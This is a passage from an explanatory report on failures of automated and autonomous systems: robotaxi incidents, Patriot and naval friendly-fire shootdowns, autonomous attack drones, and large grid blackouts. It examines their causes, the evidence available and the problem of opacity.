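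At least one of these violations had a different cause. On January 12, a remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo in Austin that a school bus had no active signals. The Waymo, which had been the first vehicle to stop for the bus, then passed it, and five human drivers also passed the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A simple count of violations would treat this as a failure of the update, although the software had stopped the car and requested help, and a person had given the wrong answer. To judge whether the remedy worked, investigators need to know how many of the later violations came from the old interaction, from remote assistants and from new causes.

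In November 2026 NHTSA began an inquiry into that question, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said every car had the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March. That period includes the summer holiday, but also the end of one school year and the start of the next. The NTSB is separately investigating the Austin violations. Koopman estimates in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the NTSB's final report will probably take 12 to 24 months from the start of its investigation.

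### The child in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a line of stopped traffic and run into the road in front of it, where an SUV hid her from view. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) puts the Waymo's speed at 17 miles per hour. The limit there was 25, but a 15-mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. The girl reported minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

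Waymo said the car braked from about 17 to under 6 miles per hour before impact, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. The company estimated in a blog post that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. If these figures are right, the software detected her quickly and responded well.

But NHTSA is also investigating whether the car was cautious enough before the child appeared, given that it was near a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). If the car had been travelling at 15 miles per hour instead of 17, and had braked equally hard from the same place, it would have stopped before it reached the child. Braking distance is proportional to the difference between the squares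 of the starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 miles per hour therefore takes 17² − 6² = 253 units of distance, while stopping completely from 15 takes 15² = 225.

Comparing the car's reactions with a human driver's at the same speed therefore leaves out the most important choice, which is the speed itself. Waymo was not necessarily at fault, since 17 mph was well below the limit and many parents drive faster past schools. Investigators can judge the choice of speed without knowing how the network works, by looking at how Waymo wants its cars to drive near schools and how fast they go there. Both federal inquiries were open when the agencies published these accounts, and the NTSB had not determined a probable cause.

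### Tesla, with and without a driver watching

Most Teslas that steer themselves use Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a feature that can handle most of a trip but requires the driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. Despite its name, it isn't an automated driving system.

NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving feature in October 2025, covering about 2.9 million cars, after reports that Teslas had run red lights or entered lanes meant for oncoming traffic. According to BGR, the agency had 58 incident reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Several of the red-light incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable fault rather than separate driver errors. A year earlier, the agency had opened another investigation after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Tesla relies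 mainly on cameras, while Waymo also uses radar and lidar, so Tesla's software may not have detected the hazards in these crashes at all.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars for an update meant to make its older Autopilot feature better at keeping drivers attentive. The following April, NHTSA began to examine whether the update was adequate, partly because cars that had received it were still crashing.

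None of these cases shows how the same software would perform alone, because a supervised car crashes only when the software makes a mistake and the driver doesn't correct it in time. Suppose the software tries to run one red light in 10,000 and drivers prevent 99% of those errors. The car then runs one red light in a million. If the software improves tenfold but drivers come to trust it and prevent only 90% of its errors, the car still runs one in a million, so the crash rate doesn't reflect either change.

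Tesla began a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat. NHTSA had asked the company beforehand how the cars would cope with poor visibility, and contacted it again after passengers posted videos that seemed to show cars breaking traffic laws. These cars are more comparable to Waymo's, especially when no employee is on board. But in the crash reports it filed for the service in 2025, Tesla withheld the descriptions of what had happened as confidential business information. Outsiders could learn that a robotaxi had crashed, but not whether it had missed an object, it had misjudged its priorities or someone else had caused the crash.

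Tesla's design may also make some causes harder to find. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash because Uber's software recorded a classification and a predicted path at each step. A single network that turns images into steering commands may leave no such record unless its designers train it to produce one. Without that record, investigators could confirm from the video that the car ran a red light but not know whether the network had failed to detect the light or had detected it and driven on.

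### Types of failure

In Tempe, in San Antonio, at the intersection with the hidden officer and beside the school buses, the software detected what mattered and then lost the information or responded badly. Waymo's cars have also failed in the way people may expect most, by not recognising something in the road. In 2025 the company recalled 1,212 cars after 16 minor collisions with gates, chains and similar obstacles, according to KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes*. NHTSA said that several of the collisions it was investigating involved clearly visible objects that a competent driver would avoid.

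| Type of failure | Examples | Was the cause found? | Role of opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | Gates and chains; some closed lanes | Partly | May have hidden gaps in perception |
| Forgotten fact | Herzberg's track in Tempe; the officer's stop signal | Yes in Tempe; the lapse but not its mechanism for the officer | Small in Tempe; unclear for the officer |
| Wrong priority | Flooded road; school buses; some closed lanes | Yes for the buses; not publicly for the flood or the lanes | Strongest for the buses, where nobody foresaw the effect of an update |
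| Wrong inference after a crash | Cruise pulling over with a pedestrian underneath | Yes | Small before the crash; secrecy afterwards |
| Ineffective fix | Closed lanes after the June update and the November 6 limits; possibly school buses | Not yet | Probably made it harder to confirm that the fix was complete |

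## Armed drones and automated air defence: the failures and their causes

Armies publish much less about their accidents than American robotaxi companies have to report. The best-documented failures date from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot used conventional automation that followed rules written by engineers, so neither shootdown was an AI failure.

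### The Tornado

Patriot tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at those it classifies as threats. Its main purpose in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, but a battery could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes two firing modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode an operator has to authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

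On the night of March 22, 2003, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes what happened next:

1. The aircraft's flight profile met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile in Patriot's computer, and the crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them.
2. The battery sent an electronic challenge, known as *identification friend or foe* (IFF), which friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado didn't answer.
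3. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both men on board.

The misclassification came from criteria that were too broad. Engineers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, but the British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been based on the threat from Iraq.

A working IFF reply would still have saved the aircraft. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's encrypted IFF before the flight, but it later failed, probably because it lost power, and nothing in the cockpit warned the aircrew. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment, possibly because the battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States. Without that gear, the battery's crew also had a poor picture of the other aircraft in the area.

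The rules of engagement did not stop a crew from firing on a friendly Tornado jet that the computer had misclassified. The crew's training made this more likely, because it taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice at spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

US Central Command blamed the British aircraft more than the British board did. According to the military news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF and found that the crew had followed existing procedures. The British board listed the IFF fault as one of eight contributory factors, several of which were American decisions about design, rules and training.

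### The Navy jet

Patriot shot down the F/A-18 despite a safeguard that commanders had added after the loss of the Tornado. They wanted each target checked again before Patriot fired, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby, which let the system stay in automatic mode without firing.

In Hawley's account, radar interference on April 2 produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

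The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes a different account in Central Command's summary, in which operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. Each report made the other operators more confident, and the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary doesn't explain how the operators confused a plane with a much faster missile.

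These accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire, even though the American military had the batteries, the crews and the records. They also differ on blame. Central Command said no discipline was warranted, while Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, wrote that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of such incidents.

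In either version, agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed. They used the same kind of radar and software, so whatever caused an error in one could easily cause the same error in the other.

### A reliable system that shot down friends

Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and these two friendly aircraft in a month when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If each sortie counts as one chance to make this mistake, the error rate was about 0.005%. Yet two of the 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. When friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles, even a very low error rate can make them a large share of the targets engaged.

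The designers had not planned for those conditions. Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, an American system built to fight nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where confusing a missile with an airliner was much less of a concern. Hawley had worried about using it in more crowded skies since before the war, and in 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers of automated air defence. After the shootdowns, one of the Army's investigators told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

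So someone who understood the rules could have seen the main problems in advance. If Hawley is right, the F/A-18 case involved a kind of opacity, because the tactical director did not foresee what his order would make the system do. But one sentence of training could have told him, while an operator can't be told in that way which objects a neural network will misclassify.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems rather than operator problems, because design choices largely determine how well people can oversee a weapon before it is ever used. The broad missile criteria fit that argument well, but the missing codes and the emphasis on trusting the software fit it less well because the Army could have corrected both without redesigning Patriot.

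After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so Hawley thinks the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so the rule did no harm. The Army later changed the training and added oversight of firing decisions, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of upgraded software, especially when events didn't follow the planned scenario.

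A person can make the same mistake without an automatic mode. In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook an F/A-18 for a Houthi anti-ship missile and shot it down as it was about to land on a US aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived. A second missile from the cruiser passed within one or two plane lengths of another jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* summarises the Navy's investigation, which found that the ship's IFF and data link had been failing and that the sailors on watch didn't know the IFF was down. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group.

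Investigators said the captain was wrong to shoot, given all the information available to him. But he had lost track of the situation, and his team couldn't help him make sense of it. Requiring a person to approve each shot is a weak safeguard if the person relies on the same faulty data as the machine.

### Why jamming favours autonomy

Most attack drones in Ukraine are less autonomous than a Patriot battery in automatic mode. A person usually picks the target, and terminal guidance finishes the attack if the radio link fails. Similarly, the developers of the Tyuvik, a light Russian attack drone, say it can strike by itself once an operator has chosen the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

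A drone that loses its link can crash, turn back, destroy itself or carry on alone, and it can hit the target only if it carries on. If autonomous navigation raises success rates from about 15% to 75%, roughly the middle of the ranges CSIS reported, an army needs between one and two drones for each hit instead of about seven. Drones can also lose their links without being jammed. A former Ukrainian drone operator told Business Insider that steep dives can cut a drone's satellite connection, according to UNIAN.

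Flying drones without a link also lets one operator handle more of them, and a drone that transmits nothing is harder for electronic intelligence to detect. In *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones*, a Ukrainian officer describes setting a target and leaving a small swarm to determine which drone attacks first and when.

But some makers choose a more cautious fallback. The Latvian interceptor Blaze, which hunts other aircraft, destroys itself if it loses contact, UNIAN reports.

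Having a person choose the target also protects less than it seems to. The operator may have misread a blurred video feed, or civilians may reach the truck after the link is lost. The software could also lose sight of the marked truck behind a building and then follow a similar one. Ukraine's rules currently prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, according to the Bulgarian article *Украински AI*, but once the link has failed, nobody can check that the drone is still following the object its operator marked.

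### The Swedish test

The Swedish drone that attacked a vehicle by itself in January 2026 faced much easier conditions than it would in a war. People had set the area where it could act and pressed a button to start it. The drone searched for targets for about 200 seconds and finished the mission in under 320, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*. TechRadar reports that the drone stayed connected throughout, although it did not need the link.

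Scaleout, the Swedish company that supplied the software, described its approach in *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026). A learned model recognises objects, and a scoring formula then ranks them by criteria that people can adjust for each mission. Engineers can therefore read the formula that ranks the targets, but not how the model decides what each object is. If the model mistook a harvester for a radar vehicle, the formula, working as designed, would give it a radar vehicle's priority.

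The test shows that a small drone can find, rank and attack a target without anyone steering it. The range was controlled and had few objects on it, so the test doesn't measure how often the drone would get this wrong. BAE Systems Bofors, the arms maker that ran the event, did not mention the strike in its press release.

### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026 had more autonomy than terminal guidance provides. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which draws on a New York Times investigation, reports that operators launched it with about five others towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. The drones had no radio link to their operators. As this one approached, its software chose a target, most likely the station's propane tanks. The drone missed, hit the wall of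 an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there.

Ukrainian specialists had two main reasons to think no one was flying the Russian drone that killed three Ukrainians. The drones they recovered had cameras and onboard computers but no antennas to communicate with an operator, according to IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. They could also read the list of targets in the unencrypted code, according to Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026).

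This is strong evidence that the weapon was autonomous, but it doesn't show that the software misidentified anything. If the tanks were the target, the software may have recognised them correctly and the drone then missed, as it could have with a human pilot. A hit on tanks full of propane might have killed more people. And the operators had already decided to send explosive drones to a petrol station in a city.

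Opacity may have contributed little to the deaths. Investigators could read the list of targets, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the Russian operators would have called off the attack if they had understood the network better. But the operators launched a weapon without knowing exactly what it would hit or when, which is the uncertainty the International Committee of the Red Cross objects to. They also could not stop it when people took shelter nearby.

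### Disputed attacks in Libya and near Bakhmut

Many people had already attributed a 2020 attack on people in Libya to an autonomous drone. The claim comes from a report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which described how Turkish-backed forces allied with the Tripoli government pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. According to the report, the troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft "or" by lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone.

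If that "or" means either type could have been responsible, piloted aircraft may have done all of it. The next paragraph makes this less likely, because it describes continual harassment from unmanned aircraft "and" autonomous weapons, so the panel evidently believed both had taken part. But it called the drones "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity", which describes what they could do, not how anyone used them on a particular day. A person can also fly a Kargu-2 by hand, as the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* points out.

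The panel listed the transfer of Kargu-2s to Libya as a Turkish breach of the arms embargo, so their presence is much better supported than their use in autonomous mode. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel didn't say for certain that the drones killed anyone. Without a flight log, a recording or a witness from the unit that launched them, the incident should be counted only as a possible autonomous attack.

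A Ukrainian claim is more explicit but not much better documented. In June 2026 Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, head of a drone company, told New Scientist about a test two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Ten drones flew three to five kilometres towards the front and then switched to a mode in which they looked for people, buildings and vehicles to attack. OKO.press' *(Mroczna) przyszłość już tu jest* reports that the unit had no contact with the drones after launch and no footage of what they did. Piloted drones later found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck, and the unit concluded that the ten drones were responsible.

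Kokhanovskyi was not at the test, and Ukraine's defence ministry did not answer questions about it. The accounts also differ on the number of deaths, and *Украински AI* gives two. On an active front, artillery or another drone could have killed the same men. The test may well have happened as he described, but nobody knows what the drones detected, so nobody can use it to judge how accurately they chose their targets.

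### What a hit rate leaves out

Manufacturers' figures cannot replace these missing records. Ryan Tseng, president of the American company Shield AI, told Aviation Week that munitions using the company's software hit their targets at least 75% of the time in real conflicts (*Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*). The published summary of the claim gives no method, number of strikes or definition of a hit.

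Suppose an army launches 100 drones. Twenty are lost on the way, 20 never find a target, and 60 attack, of which 45 hit what they aimed at. The maker can truthfully report a hit rate of 75%, although only 45% of the drones launched hit what they aimed at. If five of the 45 hit civilian lorries that the software mistook for military ones, the reported rate would still be 75%.

A hit rate is also less certain when it is based on fewer attacks. Fifteen hits in 20 attacks is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51% to 91%. For the same rate over 200 attacks, the interval would be about 68% to 81%.

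Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that the number of successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, according to Hindustan Times. This does not show whether the success rate improved; if attempts rose twentyfold, the rate halved. The ministry's tests that month were more informative because it stated what counted as success. Each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls, but the task did not require the drone to leave a civilian vehicle alone.

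Companies also choose which trials to announce and have little reason to publicise failures, so their announcements can't show how often American trials fail. In January 2026, for example, Auterion (2026) reported that one operator had used three of its drones to destroy three targets at once on a range in Florida. A system that hits only 37% of the time would still hit all three targets in about one trial in 20.

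### How well each kind of failure is documented

| Failure | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Mistaken identity | Documented in conventional air defence; mostly argument for drones with learned recognition |
| Not noticing a surrender | Argument |
| Harming civilians near a target | Documented deaths in Zaporizhzhia, though perhaps from a miss |
| Distribution shift | Developers' statements, including one from a field test |
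| Navigation error after losing contact | Argument |
| No means of recall | Documented |

A drone that uses machine learning to identify targets could repeat Patriot's mistake in a city, where civilian vehicles far outnumber military ones. Suppose an area contains 1,000 civilian vehicles and one military truck. The drone's software detects a military truck 90% of the time and mistakes a civilian vehicle for one once in 1,000 times. On average it will flag 0.9 military trucks and one civilian vehicle, so more than half of the vehicles it flags will be civilian. These numbers are invented, and real ones would depend on the drone and the place.

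Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* uses a fictional strike to show another way mistaken identity could happen. An analyst has three minutes to review a machine-generated case against a man, including translations the analyst can't check. Software then identifies boxes and "military-aged males" in drone footage, and each doubtful result makes the next seem more convincing. The scenario is plausible and resembles the way the two Patriot batteries reinforced each other's error, but it isn't a record of an actual strike.

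The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned about the danger to surrendering soldiers, but that danger also remains theoretical. According to Kokhanovskyi, everything in the search area was expected to die. If that is accurate, the drones would probably have attacked a surrendering soldier too, but nobody has reported that they did.

Developers themselves acknowledge distribution shift. Scaleout says heavy fog challenged its detection models in Arctic trials, but doesn't say how many objects they missed. It also says camouflage or unfamiliar targets will degrade a model over time. Its chief executive, Andreas Hellander, says a model trained in the desert won't work well in a city, according to TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems*. Companies have little reason to invent such weaknesses, though Scaleout also sells a remedy, a system for updating models in the field.

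A drone that has lost contact can't receive updates. The analyst Samuel Bendett said in Defense News' *European drone builders tinker with AI in navigation and targeting* (2025) that it would then decide whether to strike based only on the data on board, even if the battlefield had changed since engineers loaded them. A drone trained last month might not recognise a vehicle that aid workers began using last week.

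A drone that flies a long way without contact may also go to the wrong place. An expert interviewed by UNN warned that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could lead a drone to endanger friendly troops or civilians. A steady heading error of one degree would put it about 3.5 kilometres off course by the end. Many drones compare camera images with stored maps to correct their course, which can keep errors from building up, but snow or bomb damage could make the ground harder to match.

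The lack of a means of recall is different because it's often deliberate. The builders of the Zaporizhzhia drones gave them no antenna through which anyone could recall them. A means of recall isn't always enough. Operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight, and the Army board thought the tactical director had enough information to do so before the missile hit the F/A-18. Hawley thought that judgment relied on hindsight, since the crew probably did not know they had fired at a friendly jet.

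### Why causes are hard to establish

The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado could explain so much because two allies cooperated. Its investigators had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from both British and American witnesses. The Ministry of Defence acknowledged that it could not have built such an accurate picture without the US Army's help, which an enemy would have no reason to give.

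Even friendly militaries withhold much of what they learn. The Defense Science Board published a short summary of its work on Patriot and classified the full report. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18, and the Navy removed the names of those responsible and any punishments they received from its Gettysburg report. Some of this secrecy protects soldiers, since an enemy could exploit a known weakness in air defences. It also protects officers and manufacturers from embarrassment, and outsiders usually can't tell which purpose it serves.

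Attack drones are even harder to investigate because they are built to explode. The Zaporizhzhia investigators were lucky that the computers in two of the drones they examined survived and that the software was unencrypted. A drone that hits its target squarely probably leaves less evidence, so the attacks investigators can study may not be typical.

Even if a drone's computer survives the impact, it may not hold a record of the last seconds like the one investigators had after the Uber crash in Tempe. Without that record, investigators may be unable to tell whether a drone that hit an apartment building mistook it for something else, steered badly towards the right target, or was damaged by air defences on the way in. Better training images might prevent the first of these failures but not the other two.

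The evidence is also split between the two enemies, and no neutral investigator has both parts. Ukraine has the wreckage from Zaporizhzhia and the witnesses, while Russia has the training images, the test results and the operators' orders. The public account therefore comes mostly from Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the debris. These sources have good reason to draw attention to a Russian attack on civilians. They may still be right, and outsiders could check physical details such as a missing antenna, but probably only the Russian developers know whether their software had missed propane tanks before.

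## Blackouts from conventional automation and unmodelled equipment

Blackout investigators can usually publish far more than the specialists who examined the Zaporizhzhia drones, because no enemy holds half the evidence. They have studied two very large blackouts in detail, one in North America in 2003 and one in Spain and Portugal in 2025. Across the two, they blamed ordinary software, simple protective devices, poor decisions and equipment whose behaviour nobody had modelled. They did not blame a learned controller for either blackout.

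### How a grid stays stable

A grid must keep its frequency and voltage within narrow limits. *Frequency* is the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, normally 50 in Europe and 60 in North America. It is almost the same across a connected grid because the large generators turn in step. If customers use more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls, and if many customers suddenly stop using power, it rises. Operators correct small differences by adjusting generation. As a last resort when frequency falls, automatic devices cut off some customers to keep the power on for the rest. Engineers call this *load shedding*.

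*Voltage*, the electrical pressure that drives current through the wires, varies from place to place. It depends heavily on *reactive power*, energy that moves back and forth between equipment and the grid in every cycle without doing useful work. As the power engineer Janusz Bialek explains in *Iberian blackout*, equipment that produces reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A transmission line does both. It absorbs more than it produces when it carries a lot of current, but the reverse is true when it carries little, so voltage can rise because lines are carrying less power.

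Protective relays respond only to local measurements. A relay at a solar farm, for example, disconnects the farm before high voltage can damage it. The grid then loses the farm's power and any reactive power absorption it was providing, which changes the voltage at every other relay in the area.

### North America, 2003

On August 14, 2003, about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power. The investigation by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) traced the blackout to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid:

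1. In the early afternoon, FirstEnergy's Eastlake power station shut down unexpectedly.
2. At 2:14 p.m. the program that alerted FirstEnergy's operators to problems stopped working. The operators didn't notice.
3. Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three high-voltage lines touched trees that FirstEnergy had failed to trim, and relays disconnected them one after another.
4. At 4:05 p.m. a relay disconnected a fourth line, called Sammis-Star. No tree had touched it, but it was carrying so much current at such low voltage that the relay's settings could not distinguish the overload from a short circuit.
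5. The loss of Sammis-Star closed the high-voltage route from eastern to northern Ohio, and the power moved to neighbouring lines that could not carry it. The cascade reached its full extent within about seven minutes.

The alarm failure was an ordinary software bug. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), the system had about four million lines of C code. Two parts of the program could write to the same data at the same time, and when they did, the alarm software got stuck in an endless loop. The system had run for more than three million hours across its sites without this happening. By the 3/*n* formula, that record would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about one per million hours, low enough to reassure most buyers.

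Engineers could read every line of this code, but they took weeks to find the bug even after they knew it existed. Learned controllers are harder to inspect than ordinary code, but a program this large is readable only in the sense that someone could read any particular line.

FirstEnergy's operators had an hour between the first tree contact and the loss of Sammis-Star, and the Task Force concluded that they could have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off part of the Cleveland area, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. But without alarms, they didn't know how many lines they had lost, and few operators would deliberately black out part of a city while their screens showed no emergency.

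The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, did not count the bug as a cause. Its *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to the decisions of people and organisations instead of to "inanimate events" such as a failed alarm or a tree touching a line. This assigns responsibility sensibly, since FirstEnergy could have trimmed its trees and checked that its alarms worked. But it understates the software's importance, because working alarms would have given the operators a chance to make up for the other mistakes.

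### Spain and Portugal, 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate, led by engineers from Austria and Hungary. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) calls the outage the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

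The trouble began half an hour earlier, when power on the grid started to swing back and forth. The panel traced the first oscillation, from 12:03 to 12:08, to power electronics in one area of southern Spain. Bialek attributes it to malfunctioning controls at a solar plant. A second, slower oscillation followed at 12:19. Operators stopped the swings by reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France, but this raised the voltage because many lines then carried less power. They had also switched off some *shunt reactors*, coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations.

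By 12:32 the grid looked calm again. POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives most of the sequence that followed, and the trade publication Digital Substation gives the final time and the total demand lost:

| Time | Event | Power lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output; small wind and solar units reduce output or disconnect | About 500 MW and 208 MW |
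| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with the plants behind it | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants disconnect in several provinces | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe; load shedding starts | – |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | – |
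| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, disconnects | – |
| 12:33:29 | Total blackout | 25,638 MW of demand in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal |

The three large disconnections totalled only 2,010 MW, about 6% of the demand that was eventually lost. They did so much damage because most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. A plant that absorbed 20 units while generating 100 MW would absorb 10 units at 50 MW and none after it disconnected. Each plant that shut down therefore raised the voltage for the others.

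In an invented example, five plants are set to disconnect at 435, 436, 437, 438 and 439 kilovolts (kV), and each disconnection raises the voltage by 1.5 kV. If the voltage drifts up from 434 to 435 kV, the first plant disconnects, which raises the voltage to 436.5 kV. The second plant then disconnects, raising it to 438 kV, and the third and fourth follow, raising it to 441 kV. The fifth then disconnects too, so a drift of 1 kV has disconnected all five plants. If they had all been set to stay connected up to 440 kV, the drift would not have disconnected any of them.

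Spain's rules left little margin between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which generators could disconnect. They let the 400 kV network run at up to 435 kV, compared with the usual European limit of 420 kV, but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some generators were set to disconnect at lower voltages than the rules allowed, or disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Digital Substation reports that at least ten disconnections broke the rules. Klaus Kaschnitz, one of the panel's leaders, said in Eurasia Review's *Iberian Blackout Was ‘First Of Its Kind’, EU Expert Panel Concludes* that the grid was more or less impossible to save once the voltage had passed 440 kV.

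As plants disconnected, the frequency fell, and automatic devices cut off customers as designed, as a last line of defence. Those customers had been absorbing reactive power, and without them the lines carried even less current, so Bialek says the load shedding pushed the voltage higher still. Its designers had prepared for a shortage of power, not a surge in voltage. The grid had met the N-1 rule that morning, but that rule covers only the loss of a single component.

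Operators in Ohio had an hour to act, whereas those in Spain had 22 seconds between the Granada disconnection and the start of the separation from the European grid. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was connected, and staff had to switch on the rest by hand, which took too long. The panel therefore recommends controlling the reactors automatically. In this case at least, simple automation would have been safer than manual control.

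No AI system appears among the causes the panel identified. ENTSO-E's chair said that nothing in the findings pointed to a cyber-attack, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC), points out that the problem was not simply too much renewable energy. Solar plants can help to control voltage if their settings allow it, and Portugal's rules already required them to do so.

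### Missing records

Engineers need time-stamped relay records to explain a cascade, and in Spain some of these did not exist. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it could not determine why some generators had disconnected before the blackout, because their owners had no fault recordings. Some clocks were not synchronised accurately enough to put events in order, which matters when 928 MW is lost in about a second. The grid operator couldn't observe some parts of the network, so the panel had to estimate what had disconnected there.

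Rooftop solar was the largest blind spot. Neither the national operator nor the local network companies could monitor most of these systems, so the panel relied on data from inverter manufacturers to show that the systems had been shutting down as the voltage rose. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* reports that investigators promptly got the information they needed from the grid operators in Portugal and France but had more trouble with third parties in Spain.

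These gaps leave the panel's account of the first minute incomplete. A different kind of cause is unlikely, since the later and larger disconnections came from overvoltage relays. But the gaps show that devices with readable logic can be as hard to investigate as opaque ones if nobody records what they did.

### Data centres that leave without warning

Since 2024, the same combination of simple devices and unknown settings has appeared in data centres, which are among the grid's largest customers. Their control equipment switches them to batteries and backup generators when the grid's voltage looks abnormal, so within a fraction of a second the grid can lose as much demand as a town.

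On the evening of July 10, 2024, lightning protection failed on a transmission line in Virginia. Relays disconnected the line and tried to reconnect it several times, which is normal practice because many faults clear by themselves. This fault persisted, so each attempt caused another brief dip in voltage. NERC's *Incident Review* counted six dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. It found that the grid's own protection had handled all of them correctly, but that about 1,500 MW of data-centre load had disconnected itself.

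Much of the loss came from a rule that NERC learned about only afterwards, from the data centres' owners. Many data centres switched to backup power if they counted three voltage dips within a minute, and stayed on it until someone reconnected them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW then left the grid and did not return for hours.

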